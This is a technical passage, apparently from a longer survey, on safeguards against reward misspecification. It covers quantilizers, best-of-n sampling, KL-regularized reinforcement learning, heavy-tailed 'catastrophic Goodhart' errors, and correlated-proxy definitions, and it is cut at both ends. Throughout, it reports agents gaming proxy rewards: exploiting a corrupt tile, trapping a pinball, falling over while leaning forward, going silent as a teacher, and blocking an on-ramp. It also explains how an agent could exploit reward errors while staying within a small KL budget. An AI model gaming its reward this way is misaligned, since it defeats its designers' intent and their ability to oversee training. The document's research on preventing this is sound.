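The best choice is q = 0.1. The fraction should include the good plan, whose score of 4 is above 3.46, but not routine maintenance, which scores 1.

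Always taking the good plan, as the max-min agent did under this limit, would guarantee only 3.39, slightly less than the quantilizer guarantees. The quantilizer does better, even though it sometimes takes a plan that could be disastrous, because the agent doesn't know which plan is flawed. If it always took the good plan, it would take it 10.1 times as often as the reference policy does, and the good plan might be the flawed one. If the agent knew that only the extreme plan could be flawed, it would do better to avoid that plan and get 4 for certain.

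The best q here is a tenth for any k between 0.006 and 0.306. Below that range the agent should maximize, and above it the agent should imitate. The best q stays constant across the range because there are only three plans. With thousands of plans, it would change gradually with k.

Setting q too low is more dangerous than setting it too high. Demski and Garrabrant compare the setting to a knob that seems to improve performance as you turn it, while the risk grows until the system fails, possibly all at once. The table shows this pattern, since engineers who tried ever smaller fractions would see the proxy reward rise at every step. Between q = 0.1 and q = 0.01, the proxy reward rises by about half a point, while the guarantee falls by almost five.

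### When the proxy can also be too low

The bound holds only if the proxy never underrates an action. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, asked what happens without this assumption. He defined a robust reward problem as a set of actions, an explicit reward, a set of possible implicit rewards, and a distribution of human demonstrations. True performance is the sum of the explicit and implicit rewards. In the terms used so far, the explicit reward is the proxy, and the implicit reward is the reward error with its sign reversed.

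Carey assumed that the implicit reward averages at least −k over the demonstrations. The reasoning is that a good teacher may leave things out of the instructions but must then get them right when demonstrating the task. The strategy with the best guarantee depends on the other limits on the implicit reward.

If the implicit reward has an upper limit, so that no action can be better than its proxy score by more than some amount c, a quantilizer is still the best strategy. Its guarantee falls by a further c(1 − q)/q, because undetected benefits in some actions allow larger undetected harms in others for the same average. With q = 0.1 in the power-grid example, the guarantee becomes 3.46 − 9c, and imitation guarantees more once c is above about 0.25. Quantilization is therefore unsuitable when the proxy often underrates actions by a large amount, though occasional slight underrating is acceptable.

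**The implicit reward has only a lower limit.** Suppose a plan can be worse than its score by at most 5 but better by any amount. The good and extreme plans could then each have a hidden loss of 5, and routine maintenance a hidden gain of 0.5. The average over the reference policy would be −0.05, which is within the limit of 0.06, but every plan the quantilizer takes would be worse than its score by 5. The quantilizer can therefore guarantee only 4.06 − 5 = −0.94, while a maximizer can guarantee 10 − 5 = 5. If losses could be as large as 60, the maximizer's guarantee would fall to −50, and imitation would be the best choice, with a guarantee of 1.246. Carey proves that when the implicit reward has only a lower limit, the best guarantee always comes from maximizing or imitating, never from a quantilizer between them.

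**When the implicit reward has no limits**, only exact imitation of the demonstrator guarantees anything. Any other policy takes some action more often than the demonstrator does and another less often. An opponent can put a huge penalty on the first action and a huge reward on the second, so that they cancel out in the demonstrations but not under the policy.

The third case may describe many ambitious tasks. Ordinary actions can have large and unpredictable consequences, good and bad, that roughly cancel out. A quantilizer could make the bad ones ten times as likely without keeping the good ones that offset them. According to MIRI, Taylor showed that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low value. Quantilizers fit best when a task is narrow and the way people usually do it rarely has large effects beyond the task.

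Carey also warns about methods that add an imitation bonus to the reward and then pick the single action with the highest total. In a very large action space, any one action has almost no probability under the demonstrations, so always choosing it makes the density ratio enormous and leaves the possible loss unbounded.

### Experiments with quantilizers

The earliest tests used small grids. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), an agent moved around a board that had one, two or four goal tiles, each truly worth 0.9, and one corrupt tile that showed a reward of 1 but was worth nothing. Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile. After a million steps, a quantilizing agent had a similar observed reward to Q-learning and a much higher true reward, though its results varied much more. One would expect that variation from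 an agent that picks at random among tiles that look good. If it picked evenly among four goal tiles and the corrupt tile, it would choose the corrupt one a fifth of the time.

Carey's experiments used harder tasks and human demonstrations.

- In Mountain Car, a car has to get out of a valley to a finish line as quickly as possible. The proxy was how far right the car was. The data were 901 runs that the experimenter played by hand.
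- In Hopper, a simulated robot has to move forward without falling. The proxy was how far it leaned forward at the ankle. There were 3,835 human runs.
- In Video Pinball, the proxy was the game's own score. The true reward subtracted a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers, a trick that racks up points. Carey took 380 games from a public collection.

In each task he compared a reinforcement learning agent that maximized the proxy, an agent that imitated all the demonstrations, and quantilizers that imitated only the best-scoring fraction of them. The maximizers gamed all three proxies. The car stayed on the right-hand hill, the robot leaned over and fell, and the pinball agent trapped the ball.

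The quantilizers got higher true rewards than the maximizers in all three tasks. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 also did substantially better than imitation, but those with larger fractions did not. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The paper's abstract says that quantilization outperforms baselines on these tasks, but it did not consistently outperform imitation.

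These results also don't match the theory. Only Video Pinball satisfied the condition for a guarantee, since the trick there could only lower the true reward, yet quantilization did poorly in that game. One likely reason is lack of data. The top 1 percent of 380 games is about four, very little for a neural network to learn from, whereas the top 1 percent of the Hopper runs is about 38. Carey mentions two related limitations, that his quantilizers saw only samples from the reference distribution and that they copied the selected runs imperfectly. The experiments are from 2019 and used small networks, so they are weak evidence about what a quantilizer built on a current language model would do.

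### Where the trusted distribution comes from

Quantilization depends on a trusted reference policy, and Demski and Garrabrant ask where one would come from. The usual suggestion is a model trained to predict what people would do, but this can go wrong in two ways.

If a model can predict a particular person's next action with near certainty, the reference policy puts almost all its probability on that action. The top tenth of the distribution is then the same action, so the quantilizer can only imitate the person. A possible fix is to have the model predict what the person would do after small, irrelevant changes, such as seeing the options in another order or having just thought of a random word. This would produce a spread of plausible actions, but some changes might worsen the person's decisions.

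The model may also be inaccurate about rare actions. Suppose people would choose the extreme plan one time in a million, but the model assigns it a probability of one in a thousand. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 then takes it one time in a hundred, which is 10,000 times as often as people do. The guarantee is relative to the model, and errors about very rare actions are the hardest to notice in training data.

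### Why the agent samples, and why it keeps the top

The agent chooses at random to limit the density ratio, the factor by which it raises an action's probability above its reference probability. Suppose the top tenth consists of 1,000 equally likely plans, each with a reference probability of 0.0001. Sampling among them raises each probability tenfold. If the agent instead always took the plan at the 95th percentile, which looks both good and unremarkable, it would raise that plan's probability 10,000-fold. If that plan happened to be flawed, the agent would do the harm every time.

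A related suggestion is to cut off the highest scores and sample between, say, the 90th and 99th percentiles, on the grounds that an exploited flaw would be at the very top. This makes sense if the agent knows that errors get worse as scores rise, but Taylor's result assumes it has no such knowledge. If errors could be anywhere, cutting off the top gives up proxy reward and spreads the same total probability over fewer actions, which raises their density ratios. For example, the good plan's guarantee is 3.39, slightly below the 3.46 for the full tenth.

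Most people who worry about misspecified rewards think that errors concentrate among the highest-scoring actions. They would do better to write that belief into the ambiguity set and solve for the best policy, which might well leave out those actions.

### A maximizer with a short output

Some critics have argued that a quantilizer amounts to a maximizer that can output only log₂(1/q) bits, or about 3.3 bits for q = 0.1 and 10 for q = 0.001. If an agent samples about 1/q strategies from the reference distribution, there is a fair chance that one of them is in the top fraction q, and identifying it takes only about log₂(1/q) bits. Conversely, if the reference distribution resembles a random computer program, any strategy describable in n bits has a probability of around 2⁻ⁿ, so a quantilizer with q of that size will do about as well as the best strategy of that length. Researchers had already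 considered restricting an AI's output and mostly thought it insufficient, so the critics see no reason to expect more from quantilization.

This equivalence covers the proxy reward the two agents earn, not the hidden harm they cause. A maximizer that can write any 10-bit instruction may pick one that no person would ever write, such as an instruction to start a program that will finish the task, whereas a quantilizer whose reference policy is human behaviour can only pick instructions that a person might write. The critics are right about a quantilizer that samples from random programs, because nobody trusts that reference policy.

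### The price in performance

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) decides against quantilizers. It argues that they restrict all of an agent's planning and execution, which greatly reduces performance, and that the protection they offer is unlikely to be worth the loss. This assessment is based on judgement rather than measurement, and the same document says that most methods for limiting optimization remain untested in frontier systems.

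People want advanced AI to do things that they rarely or never manage themselves. Suppose a research team would find a cure for some disease once in a billion attempts. To find it reliably, a quantilizer needs a q of about one in a billion, and the guarantee then allows a billion times the average hidden harm of the team's ordinary work. That bound is reassuring only if the ordinary work is almost perfectly harmless. Quantilization can therefore get somewhat better results than people usually get, but the bound becomes useless long before the results become superhuman.

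Taylor suggested a partial solution that requires the agent to have a low impact only within a restricted domain and allows large effects elsewhere. This helps if the designers know where serious harm could occur. Taylor also showed that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

Small fractions are also hard to sample from. An agent can find the top tenth by drawing a few dozen samples and scoring them, but to find the top billionth it would need billions of samples or a trained search. There is no agreed method for such training. In a comment in Forethought's newsletter, one of the people behind a proposal for risk-averse AI called it an open problem. LessWrong's *Quantilization* page describes quantilizers as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

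### Best-of-n sampling

For moderate fractions, though, a widely used method called best-of-n sampling is very close to a quantilizer. A language model writes n answers to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. The unmodified language model is the reference policy.

Best-of-n can choose an answer only if it is among the n samples, and the chance of that is at most n times the answer's reference probability. So the density ratio never exceeds n, as *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) notes in a proof. Best-of-10 therefore has the same bound on hidden cost as a quantilizer with q = 0.1.

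Best-of-10 sampling does worse than the quantilizer under the same bound, because there is a 35 percent chance that none of the ten samples comes from the top tenth, and the agent then has to choose something worse. In the power-grid example, best-of-10 chooses routine maintenance 35 percent of the time, the good plan 64 percent and the extreme plan 1 percent. Its average proxy reward is 3.01 and its guarantee is 2.42, compared with 4.06 and 3.46 for the quantilizer. Changing the number of samples raises the guarantee to at most about 2.6, at n = 17.

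Measured by KL divergence, best-of-n departs less from the reference policy than a quantilizer does. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) bounds the divergence of best-of-n at log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.4 nats for ten samples. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 has a divergence of 2.3 nats. Which method looks more cautious therefore depends on whether one measures the average log ratio, as KL penalties do, or the largest ratio.

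Best-of-n can still hack the reward when n is large. With 1,000 samples, the power-grid agent finds the extreme plan 63 percent of the time. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) constructs cases in which the loss of true reward is at least proportional to the square root of n times the reward model's average squared error. Quadrupling the number of samples therefore doubles this minimum loss. The reward model in these cases is accurate on typical answers, but the search goes well beyond them.

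Sriraman and Block looked for a version in which extra samples do no harm. They penalized a policy for the amount by which its density ratios exceed a limit M, and proved that the best policy samples from the top 1/M of the reference distribution. This policy is exactly a quantilizer with q = 1/M, although they don't cite Taylor's paper. Carey had noticed an earlier reinvention by Mishra, Abbeel and Mordatch in 2017, for planning with a learned model of the world.

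In practice, the method draws N answers and returns one at random from the best N/M. With M = 10 and 1,000 samples, it picks from the top 100, whereas best-of-1,000 returns the highest scorer. More samples make the cutoff more precise without optimizing harder against the reward model. Sriraman and Block prove that the method's performance doesn't decay as N grows, whereas best-of-n's can. They also show that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is close to optimal by their measure, and expect people to keep using it unless they need a method that is safe to scale up.

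Their measure is the win rate, which is how often a judge prefers the chosen answer to an ordinary one. A catastrophic answer and a slightly disappointing one each count as one lost comparison. This is reasonable for chatbot replies, where people compare answers in pairs and true numerical rewards may not exist. For the power-grid agent, the win rate would count the loss of 60 as no worse than a poor maintenance schedule, so the older bound on average hidden cost is the relevant one.

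*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) still picks the highest-scoring answer, but first subtracts a penalty from each score, small for typical answers and large for unusual ones. If the penalty is always at least as large as the reward error, the corrected score never overstates the true reward, and the agent can take any number of samples. Unlike a quantilizer, this method needs a detector that recognizes the answers the reward model will misjudge.

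## KL-regularized reinforcement learning

Quantilizers and best-of-n sampling both limit how large a density ratio can become. Reinforcement learning for language models has more often used a penalty on KL divergence. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, describe the usual recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers train a reward model to predict which of two texts people will prefer. They then train the language model to score well on it, with a penalty for moving away from its original behaviour. The agent maximizes

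J(π) = Σ π(a) R(a) − λ KL(π‖π₀),

where λ is the price of one nat of divergence and π₀ is usually the language model before this training. This λ is unrelated to the one in Lanzani's rule.

### The best policy

The solution follows from the same algebra as the worst-case model in robust control. Define

π*(a) = π₀(a) exp(R(a)/λ) / Z, where Z = Σ π₀(a) exp(R(a)/λ).

The objective then becomes

J(π) = λ log Z − λ KL(π‖π*).

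The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the second is at most zero and equals zero only when π equals π*. The agent should therefore multiply each action's reference probability by exp(R(a)/λ) and rescale the results so they add up to 1. With a very large λ it imitates the reference policy, and as λ approaches zero it maximizes the proxy. It never takes an action that the reference policy never takes, because the penalty would be infinite.

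In the power-grid example, the policy changes with λ as follows.

| λ | Ordinary | Good | Extreme | Average proxy reward | Average true reward if the flaw is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited (imitation) | 0.900 | 0.099 | 0.001 | 1.31 | 1.25 |
| 10.5 | 0.870 | 0.127 | 0.002 | 1.40 | 1.27 |
| 5 | 0.828 | 0.166 | 0.006 | 1.55 | 1.21 |
| 2 | 0.628 | 0.309 | 0.063 | 2.49 | −1.27 |
| 1 | 0.082 | 0.181 | 0.737 | 8.18 | −36.1 |

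If the agent again knows only that hidden costs average at most 0.06 under the reference policy, the last column also shows the guarantee for each policy, because the extreme plan always has the highest density ratio and the whole hidden cost might fall on it. The best guarantee is about 1.27, barely more than imitation's, whereas the quantilizer's was 3.46.

The penalty does badly here because of how the density ratios depend on the scores. For any two actions a and b,

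w(a) / w(b) = exp((R(a) − R(b))/λ),

so the agent can't favour the good plan without favouring the extreme plan even more. At λ = 2, the extreme plan's ratio is 20 times the good plan's. No value of λ makes the agent take the good plan more than 36 percent of the time, because below about λ = 1.5 the extreme plan starts to displace it. The quantilizer with q = 0.1 raises the probability of both plans tenfold and stops there.

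KL divergence is also a poor measure of danger in this example. The policy at λ = 2 is 0.39 nats from the reference policy, while the safer quantilizer is 2.3 nats away. Designers could reproduce the quantilizer's behaviour with a KL penalty by capping every score at 4 and making λ very small. The agent would then avoid routine maintenance and choose between the other two plans in their reference proportions. But to choose the cap, the designers would have to know that scores above 4 aren't worth pursuing.

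### An opponent who alters the reward

The KL penalty is equivalent to a max-min rule over a particular set of rewards. Imagine an opponent who subtracts an amount Δ(a) from the proxy reward of each action, or adds to it if Δ(a) is negative. Each such alteration is a possible reward error, and R − Δ is the corresponding true reward. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, show that under a KL penalty the opponent may use any alteration that satisfies

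Σ π₀(a) exp(Δ(a)/λ) ≤ 1.

To see why, call the sum on the left N, and tilt the reference policy by the alteration to get π_Δ(a) = π₀(a) exp(Δ(a)/λ) / N. The KL divergence from any policy π to π_Δ can't be negative. Writing it out and rearranging gives

Σ π(a) Δ(a) ≤ λ KL(π‖π₀) + λ log N.

For a permitted alteration, log N is at most zero, so the opponent can lower the agent's average reward by at most λ KL(π‖π₀). The opponent achieves exactly this with

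Δ*(a) = λ log w(a),

which takes most from the actions that the agent has made much more frequent. The penalized objective therefore equals the agent's worst average reward over the permitted alterations:

Σ π(a) R(a) − λ KL(π‖π₀) = min over permitted Δ of Σ π(a) (R(a) − Δ(a)).

This is an example of convex duality. A convex function such as the KL penalty equals, at each point, the highest of the straight lines that lie below it, and each permitted alteration provides one of those lines.

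At λ = 2, the opponent's best response to the optimal policy subtracts 8.28 from the extreme plan and 2.28 from the good plan, and adds 0.72 to the ordinary one. All three plans are then worth 1.72, which is λ log Z, so the agent has no reason to change its probabilities. In *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, Ortega and Lee (2014) proved this indifference for a single decision and noted that it is typical of a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player gains by changing strategy alone. In their version, the opponent may choose any alteration but incurs a penalty that grows exponentially with its size.

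Other researchers found the same connection while trying to explain maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, a popular method that rewards an agent for varied behaviour. This reward is equivalent, up to a constant, to a KL penalty with a uniform reference policy. *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2019) showed that the method solves a game against an opponent who chooses the reward, and suggested it for tasks whose goal is uncertain. *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka, 2021) extended the result to any concave objective and proved that the resulting policy is an ordinary reward maximizer for the altered reward that the opponent picks.

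The constant affects which rewards the policy is robust to. In *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, Eysenbach and Levine (2021) concluded that maximum-entropy RL is not robust to the reward on which the agent trains. The entropy bonus makes the objective larger than the average reward the agent gets, so the objective can't be a lower bound on that reward. Brekelmans and colleagues instead measured divergence from a normalized reference policy. The set of rewards the policy is robust to then includes the original reward, and a stronger penalty makes the set larger.

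### Which reward errors the penalty covers

The permitted alterations are an awkward model of hidden costs. The average reduction in reward under the reference policy can't be positive, so the opponent has to offset any reduction in one action's reward with an increase elsewhere. Brekelmans and colleagues show this in a small grid world where an agent gets 5 points for reaching a pill and loses 1 for stepping into water. When the agent is next to the pill, the opponent lowers the reward for moving towards it and raises the rewards for moving up or down towards the water.

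A flaw that only lowers the reward of one plan is never in the set. The inequality above still applies to such flaws, since the agent's average true reward is at least J(π) − λ log N under any alteration. At λ = 2, a hidden loss of 4 on the extreme plan lowers this bound by about 0.01, and a loss of 13.8, which is 2 × ln 1,000, lowers it by 1.4. Beyond that, the bound falls by nearly 1 for each additional point of loss, reaching −44.5 at the feared loss of 60. At λ = 20, the bound for the same loss is 0.95.

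The penalty therefore protects well against errors of up to a few times λ, and against somewhat larger errors on actions that are rare under the reference policy. A designer who fears a loss of 60 needs a λ of a similar order, which leaves the agent doing little more than imitating the reference policy.

### Why the sign is reversed from multiplier preferences

Multiplier preferences lead to almost the same formula with the opposite sign. In robust control, an opponent tilts the probabilities of states towards bad outcomes, and a plan is worth −θ log of the average of exp(−u/θ). In KL-regularized learning, the agent tilts its own policy towards high scores and achieves λ log of the average of exp(R/λ). The first value is at most the average of u under the reference model, and the second is at least the average of R under the reference policy. Raising θ makes a multiplier agent less cautious,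 whereas raising λ makes a KL-regularized agent more cautious.

Ortega and Lee combine both cases in a single expression, (1/β) log Σ p₀(x) exp(βU(x)). It approaches the highest utility when β is large and positive, the average as β approaches zero, and the lowest utility when β is large and negative.

The sign matters a great deal when results depend partly on chance. Some methods treat choosing a policy as probabilistic inference. If such a method directly maximizes the likelihood of success, it maximizes the average of the exponentiated reward, which favours risk (Eysenbach and Levine, 2019).

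The extreme plan is worth 7 on average at the earlier credence of 0.05 in the flaw. A multiplier agent with θ = 2 values it at −44. The inference formula with λ = 2 gives 9.9, which is close to the plan's value without the flaw. The objective J avoids this mistake if R(a) is an average over possible outcomes, but J is then risk-neutral. An agent that distrusts its model of outcomes could first calculate each plan's multiplier value and use that as R(a).

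### The reward as evidence

Korbak and colleagues interpret the optimal policy π* as a Bayesian posterior, with the reference policy as the prior and exp(R/λ) as the evidence. Since J(π) equals a constant minus λ KL(π‖π*), training moves the policy towards this posterior, a procedure known as variational inference.

A language model needs the KL penalty even when its reward is perfect, because without it the best policy produces only the highest-scoring text. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and cite evidence of it in translation, summarization, dialogue and programming. Methods that move a model towards a target distribution without maximizing a reward also work well, so Korbak and colleagues attribute the success of KL-regularized learning to distribution matching and doubt that reinforcement learning is the right framework for adjusting language models.

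This view also separates the choice of a target distribution from the problem of sampling from it. If designers want a chatbot never to swear, the target can exclude every text that contains a curse and keep the relative probabilities of all the others. A program can sample from this target without any training, by discarding any text that contains a curse and generating another. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) uses the same equivalence to simulate reinforcement learning for black-box agents.

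The Bayesian view, however, assumes too much when the objective is misspecified, because exp(R/λ) treats every score as equally reliable. At λ = 2, a score of 10 for the extreme plan and 1 for routine maintenance amount to evidence of about 90 to 1 for the extreme plan, whether engineers have checked those scores a thousand times or never. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that language models can exploit errors in a reward model, and that their view gives little guidance on choosing settings such as λ.

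### Heavy-tailed errors

Unlike the power-grid agent, which has one suspicious plan, a language model chooses among an enormous number of possible answers, so the tail of the error distribution matters, as it does for plain maximization. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that a KL penalty can fail completely when the errors have a heavy tail under the reference policy. A tail is heavy if the probability that the error exceeds x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x.

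Suppose the error is always at least 1 and exceeds any larger number x with probability 1/x², so it averages 2. An agent can raise the probability of errors above 1,000 from one in a million to one in a hundred. Those errors average 2,000, so the average error rises by about 20, and the KL divergence is only 0.08 nats. If the agent instead raises the probability of errors above a million from one in a trillion to one in 100,000, the average error again rises by about 20, but the divergence is only 0.00015 nats. By going further into the tail, the agent can gain any amount of proxy reward with arbitrarily little divergence.

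If the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, raising their average by 20 takes at least 200 nats.

A policy that is extremely close to the reference policy can't have a much higher average true reward if the true reward has a light tail. The proxy reward can therefore grow without limit while the true reward is no higher than before training. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, although failing to improve the true reward is milder than the disaster feared in the power grid. The formula for the best policy also fails, because Z is infinite for every λ when the proxy reward has a heavy tail.

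Light-tailed errors are harmless if they are also independent of the true reward. Since R = T + e, the factor exp(R/λ) splits into exp(T/λ) × exp(e/λ). If both factors have finite averages, the agent shifts the distribution of true reward exactly as it would if it could observe T, and favoring high error does not change that distribution. Kwa and colleagues prove that the average true reward then grows without limit as λ approaches zero, provided the true reward has no upper bound.

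A fixed limit on KL divergence doesn't solve the heavy-tail problem. Kwa and colleagues describe an agent that can adjust the quality of its answers, how often it exploits errors in the reward, and how large those errors are. Once large errors provide most of its score, the agent loses little by letting quality fall, so it uses its limited divergence to exploit errors. A bounded or light-tailed reward function prevents the problem.

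They then tested the tails of two open reward models, one based on the language model Pythia 1.4B and the other called Starling 7B-alpha.

- On 30,000 sequences of random tokens (the word fragments that language models process), the Pythia model's rewards were roughly normal. Starling's were ambiguous.
- On 16,000 sequences written by the chatbot Llama 7B-chat, which is a more realistic reference policy, Starling's rewards were also roughly normal.
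- A search for high-scoring sequences found some that Llama would almost never write. A policy that used the best of them 1 percent of the time would be 13.35 nats from Llama, yet its average reward would rise by less than 0.03.

These reward models showed no clear sign of heavy tails. But the tests measured rewards rather than errors, because nobody could observe the true reward. Light-tailed rewards suggest that the errors are light-tailed too, but don't prove it.

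Independence is the more doubtful condition, and Kwa and colleagues think it probably fails in practice. The power-grid example shows that a light tail isn't enough without it. No error there exceeds 60, so the tail is as light as possible, but the agent still does badly at λ = 2 because the error falls on the plan with the highest score. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why training on imperfect rewards has worked as well as it has.

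### When the reference policy is an imitation

As with quantilization, the reference policy is often a model trained to predict people's actions, and it can be wrong about rare ones. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that keeping an agent close to such a model may not keep it close to the people the model imitates.

Suppose people would never choose the extreme plan, but the imitator gives it a probability of 0.001 because it has too little evidence to rule it out. The divergence from the people to the imitator is only 0.001 nats, so the imitator is very accurate by this measure. An agent that takes the plan 1 percent of the time has a divergence of only 0.014 nats from the imitator, but its divergence from the people is infinite because it does something they never do. Training keeps the divergence from the people to the imitator small,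 and the penalty keeps the divergence from the agent to the imitator small, but neither limits the divergence from the agent to the people.

Cohen and colleagues prove a stronger result for an idealized imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about human behavior and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. The argument has four steps.

1. Take any hypothesis about how people act, and some simple event that has never happened before.
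2. Construct a second hypothesis, under which people act in the same way until the event happens and then pursue the agent's reward as effectively as possible.
3. The second program needs only a few more bits, enough to describe the event, the reward and a search for a good policy. If it needs n more bits, its initial weight is at least 2⁻ⁿ times that of the first.
4. No past data can distinguish the two hypotheses, because the event has never happened. The imitator therefore still gives the second one a meaningful probability when it does.

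An agent can wait for the event and then act as the second hypothesis predicts. The total KL divergence is about n bits, however long the agent goes on acting. If n is 30, that is about 21 nats. The divergence per action looks tiny when this total is averaged over a long lifetime, so Cohen and colleagues advise developers to watch the total.

More training data hardly helps, because the complexity of the simplest event that hasn't happened yet grows with the data more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

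Another experiment tested the idea on the language model Mixtral-8x7B. One copy played a student, and the agent played a teacher whose reward depended on how positive the student's replies sounded. The reference policy was Mixtral before reinforcement learning. A fixed penalty was difficult to tune because it either had no effect or prevented the agent from learning. The experiment therefore used a strict limit of 10 or 20 nats on the KL divergence from the reference policy over a whole conversation.

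With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and each empty reply counted as neutral, which earned a reward of 0.5. Most of the divergence came from the first few silences. After those, the model gave further silence a high probability, so staying silent added almost no divergence. In comparisons of transcripts, GPT-3.5 rated the untrained model's teaching above the 20-nat agent's 89 percent of the time and above the 10-nat agent's 85 percent of the time.

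A divergence of 10 nats corresponds roughly to behaviour that has a one in 22,000 chance under the reference policy. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly ignores a student in this way, so the agent probably diverged more from people than from the model that imitates them. Silence was no less common in longer conversations with the same total limit on divergence. The experiment supports the claim that agents can switch an imitator to simple, inhuman behaviour with little divergence, but it doesn't test the claim that the best policies for a reward tend to be simple.

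Measures of distance other than KL divergence are not necessarily better. Cohen and colleagues show that if designers limit total variation distance, which adds up the absolute differences between the two policies' probabilities, the agent increases the probability only of actions that maximize the proxy. This happens even when the reference policy imitates people perfectly.

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the imitator with a pessimistic one, which considers several plausible hypotheses about people and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. If the true hypothesis is among them, the agent's divergence from this imitator is at least as large as its divergence from people, so limiting the first also limits the second. The probabilities may add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the agent asks a person for help. Nobody has a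 practical way to compute this imitator. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might approximate it, but they are reluctant to rely on that where mistakes could be catastrophic.

### How far training still uses the penalty

Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that all of the most advanced language models were KL-regularized to a predictive model. Training recipes published in 2025 and 2026 vary much more. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) reports that most algorithms for learning from human feedback still include a KL penalty. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) lists the penalty as part of standard GRPO, a common algorithm that samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. *ReviewGuard* (2026), which trains a model to assist with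 peer review, uses a KL coefficient of 0.1 to prevent over-optimization.

Developers who train models to reason about problems with checkable answers often drop the KL penalty. *DAPO* (2025) argues that such a model has to move far from its starting point anyway, so the restriction is unnecessary. It also replaces the learned reward model with a rule that compares the final answer with the correct one, because learned reward models are prone to reward hacking. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) omits the penalty in its main experiments. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) omits it because its two graphics processors didn't have enough memory for both the policy and the reference model.

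Dropping the penalty is reasonable to the extent that the checker is right, but the penalty has other uses. *APO* (2025) found that models that process both images and text improved faster at reasoning without the penalty, but kept more of their general abilities with it. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO collapsed without a KL term when rewards were sparse. That term measured distance from the policy that generated the latest training data, so it stabilized learning without keeping the agent close to a trusted policy.

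The penalty may add little protection even when developers keep it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) observes that an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training at a chosen divergence, and that in Gao and colleagues' measurements it increased proxy reward at a given divergence but not true reward. The coefficients are also small. Suppose the scores in the power-grid example were divided by 10, so that the highest was 1. A coefficient of 0.1 would then give the same policy as λ = 1 in the table above, and the agent would take the extreme plan 74 percent of the time. The comparison with GRPO is only rough, because GRPO rescales the rewards within each group of answers.

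In practice, developers estimate the KL divergence from sampled answers instead of computing it exactly. Tang and colleagues note that developers often clip the logarithm of the density ratio to keep rare extreme values from destabilizing training. If the limit were 3, the penalty for each use of the extreme plan would stop rising once the agent took it about 20 times as often as the reference policy does. Clipping therefore weakens the penalty for the actions whose frequency has risen most. Tang and colleagues' bound on the damage from reward-model errors depends on a chi-squared measure of distance, which is more sensitive to such actions than KL is.

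The estimate can also push training in slightly the wrong direction. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) compared several versions of the penalty by training Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems. The versions whose gradients were correct on average always did better than a biased version that adds a particular estimate of the divergence directly to the training loss. Standard GRPO uses that biased version, according to *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*.

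## Guarding against every reward correlated with the proxy

Designers can rarely say how large a proxy's errors might be, but they can often check whether it correlates with what they want under ordinary behaviour. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses this correlation to define reward hacking and to derive a penalty against it.

### What counts as a proxy

An agent that maximizes the negative of the true reward does very badly, but nobody would call this reward hacking, because the negated reward was never a reasonable proxy. A definition of reward hacking therefore has to specify which proxies are reasonable. Under a 2022 definition by Joar Skalse and coauthors, a proxy is unhackable only if it is a rescaled copy of the true reward, which almost no real proxy is. Other researchers require the proxy's error to stay within a fixed limit everywhere, but real proxies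 can be wrong by enormous amounts in situations their designers didn't anticipate.

Laidlaw and colleagues instead require a positive correlation, r, between the proxy and the true reward over the states and actions that a reference policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for such a proxy gets less true reward than the reference policy. In a traffic simulator, for example, a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers, and average speed is a proxy for short commutes. The two are correlated when people drive normally. But a car trained to maximize average speed stops on the on-ramp forever, which keeps highway traffic fast and blocks the cars behind it.

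The same pattern appeared in simulations of pandemic policy and insulin dosing, in a small grid world where a robot waters tomatoes, and in a chatbot trained with a learned reward model. In each, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the reference policy, but training on the proxy alone produced a policy with lower true reward than the reference policy.

In the power-grid example, the correlation is 1 if the feared flaw isn't real but 0.21 if it is, even though the reference policy chooses the extreme plan only one time in a thousand. The maximizer, with a true reward of −50, is clearly reward hacking. By this definition, so is the KL-regularized policy at λ = 5, whose true reward of 1.21 is slightly below the reference policy's 1.246.

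### From correlation to a penalty

Suppose first that the agent knows the average ē and the standard deviation σ of the reward error under the reference policy. The chi-squared divergence is the variance of the density ratio:

χ² = Σ π₀(a) (w(a) − 1)² = Σ π(a) w(a) − 1.

When the agent moves from the reference policy to π, the average error rises by

Σ π₀(a) (w(a) − 1) (e(a) − ē).

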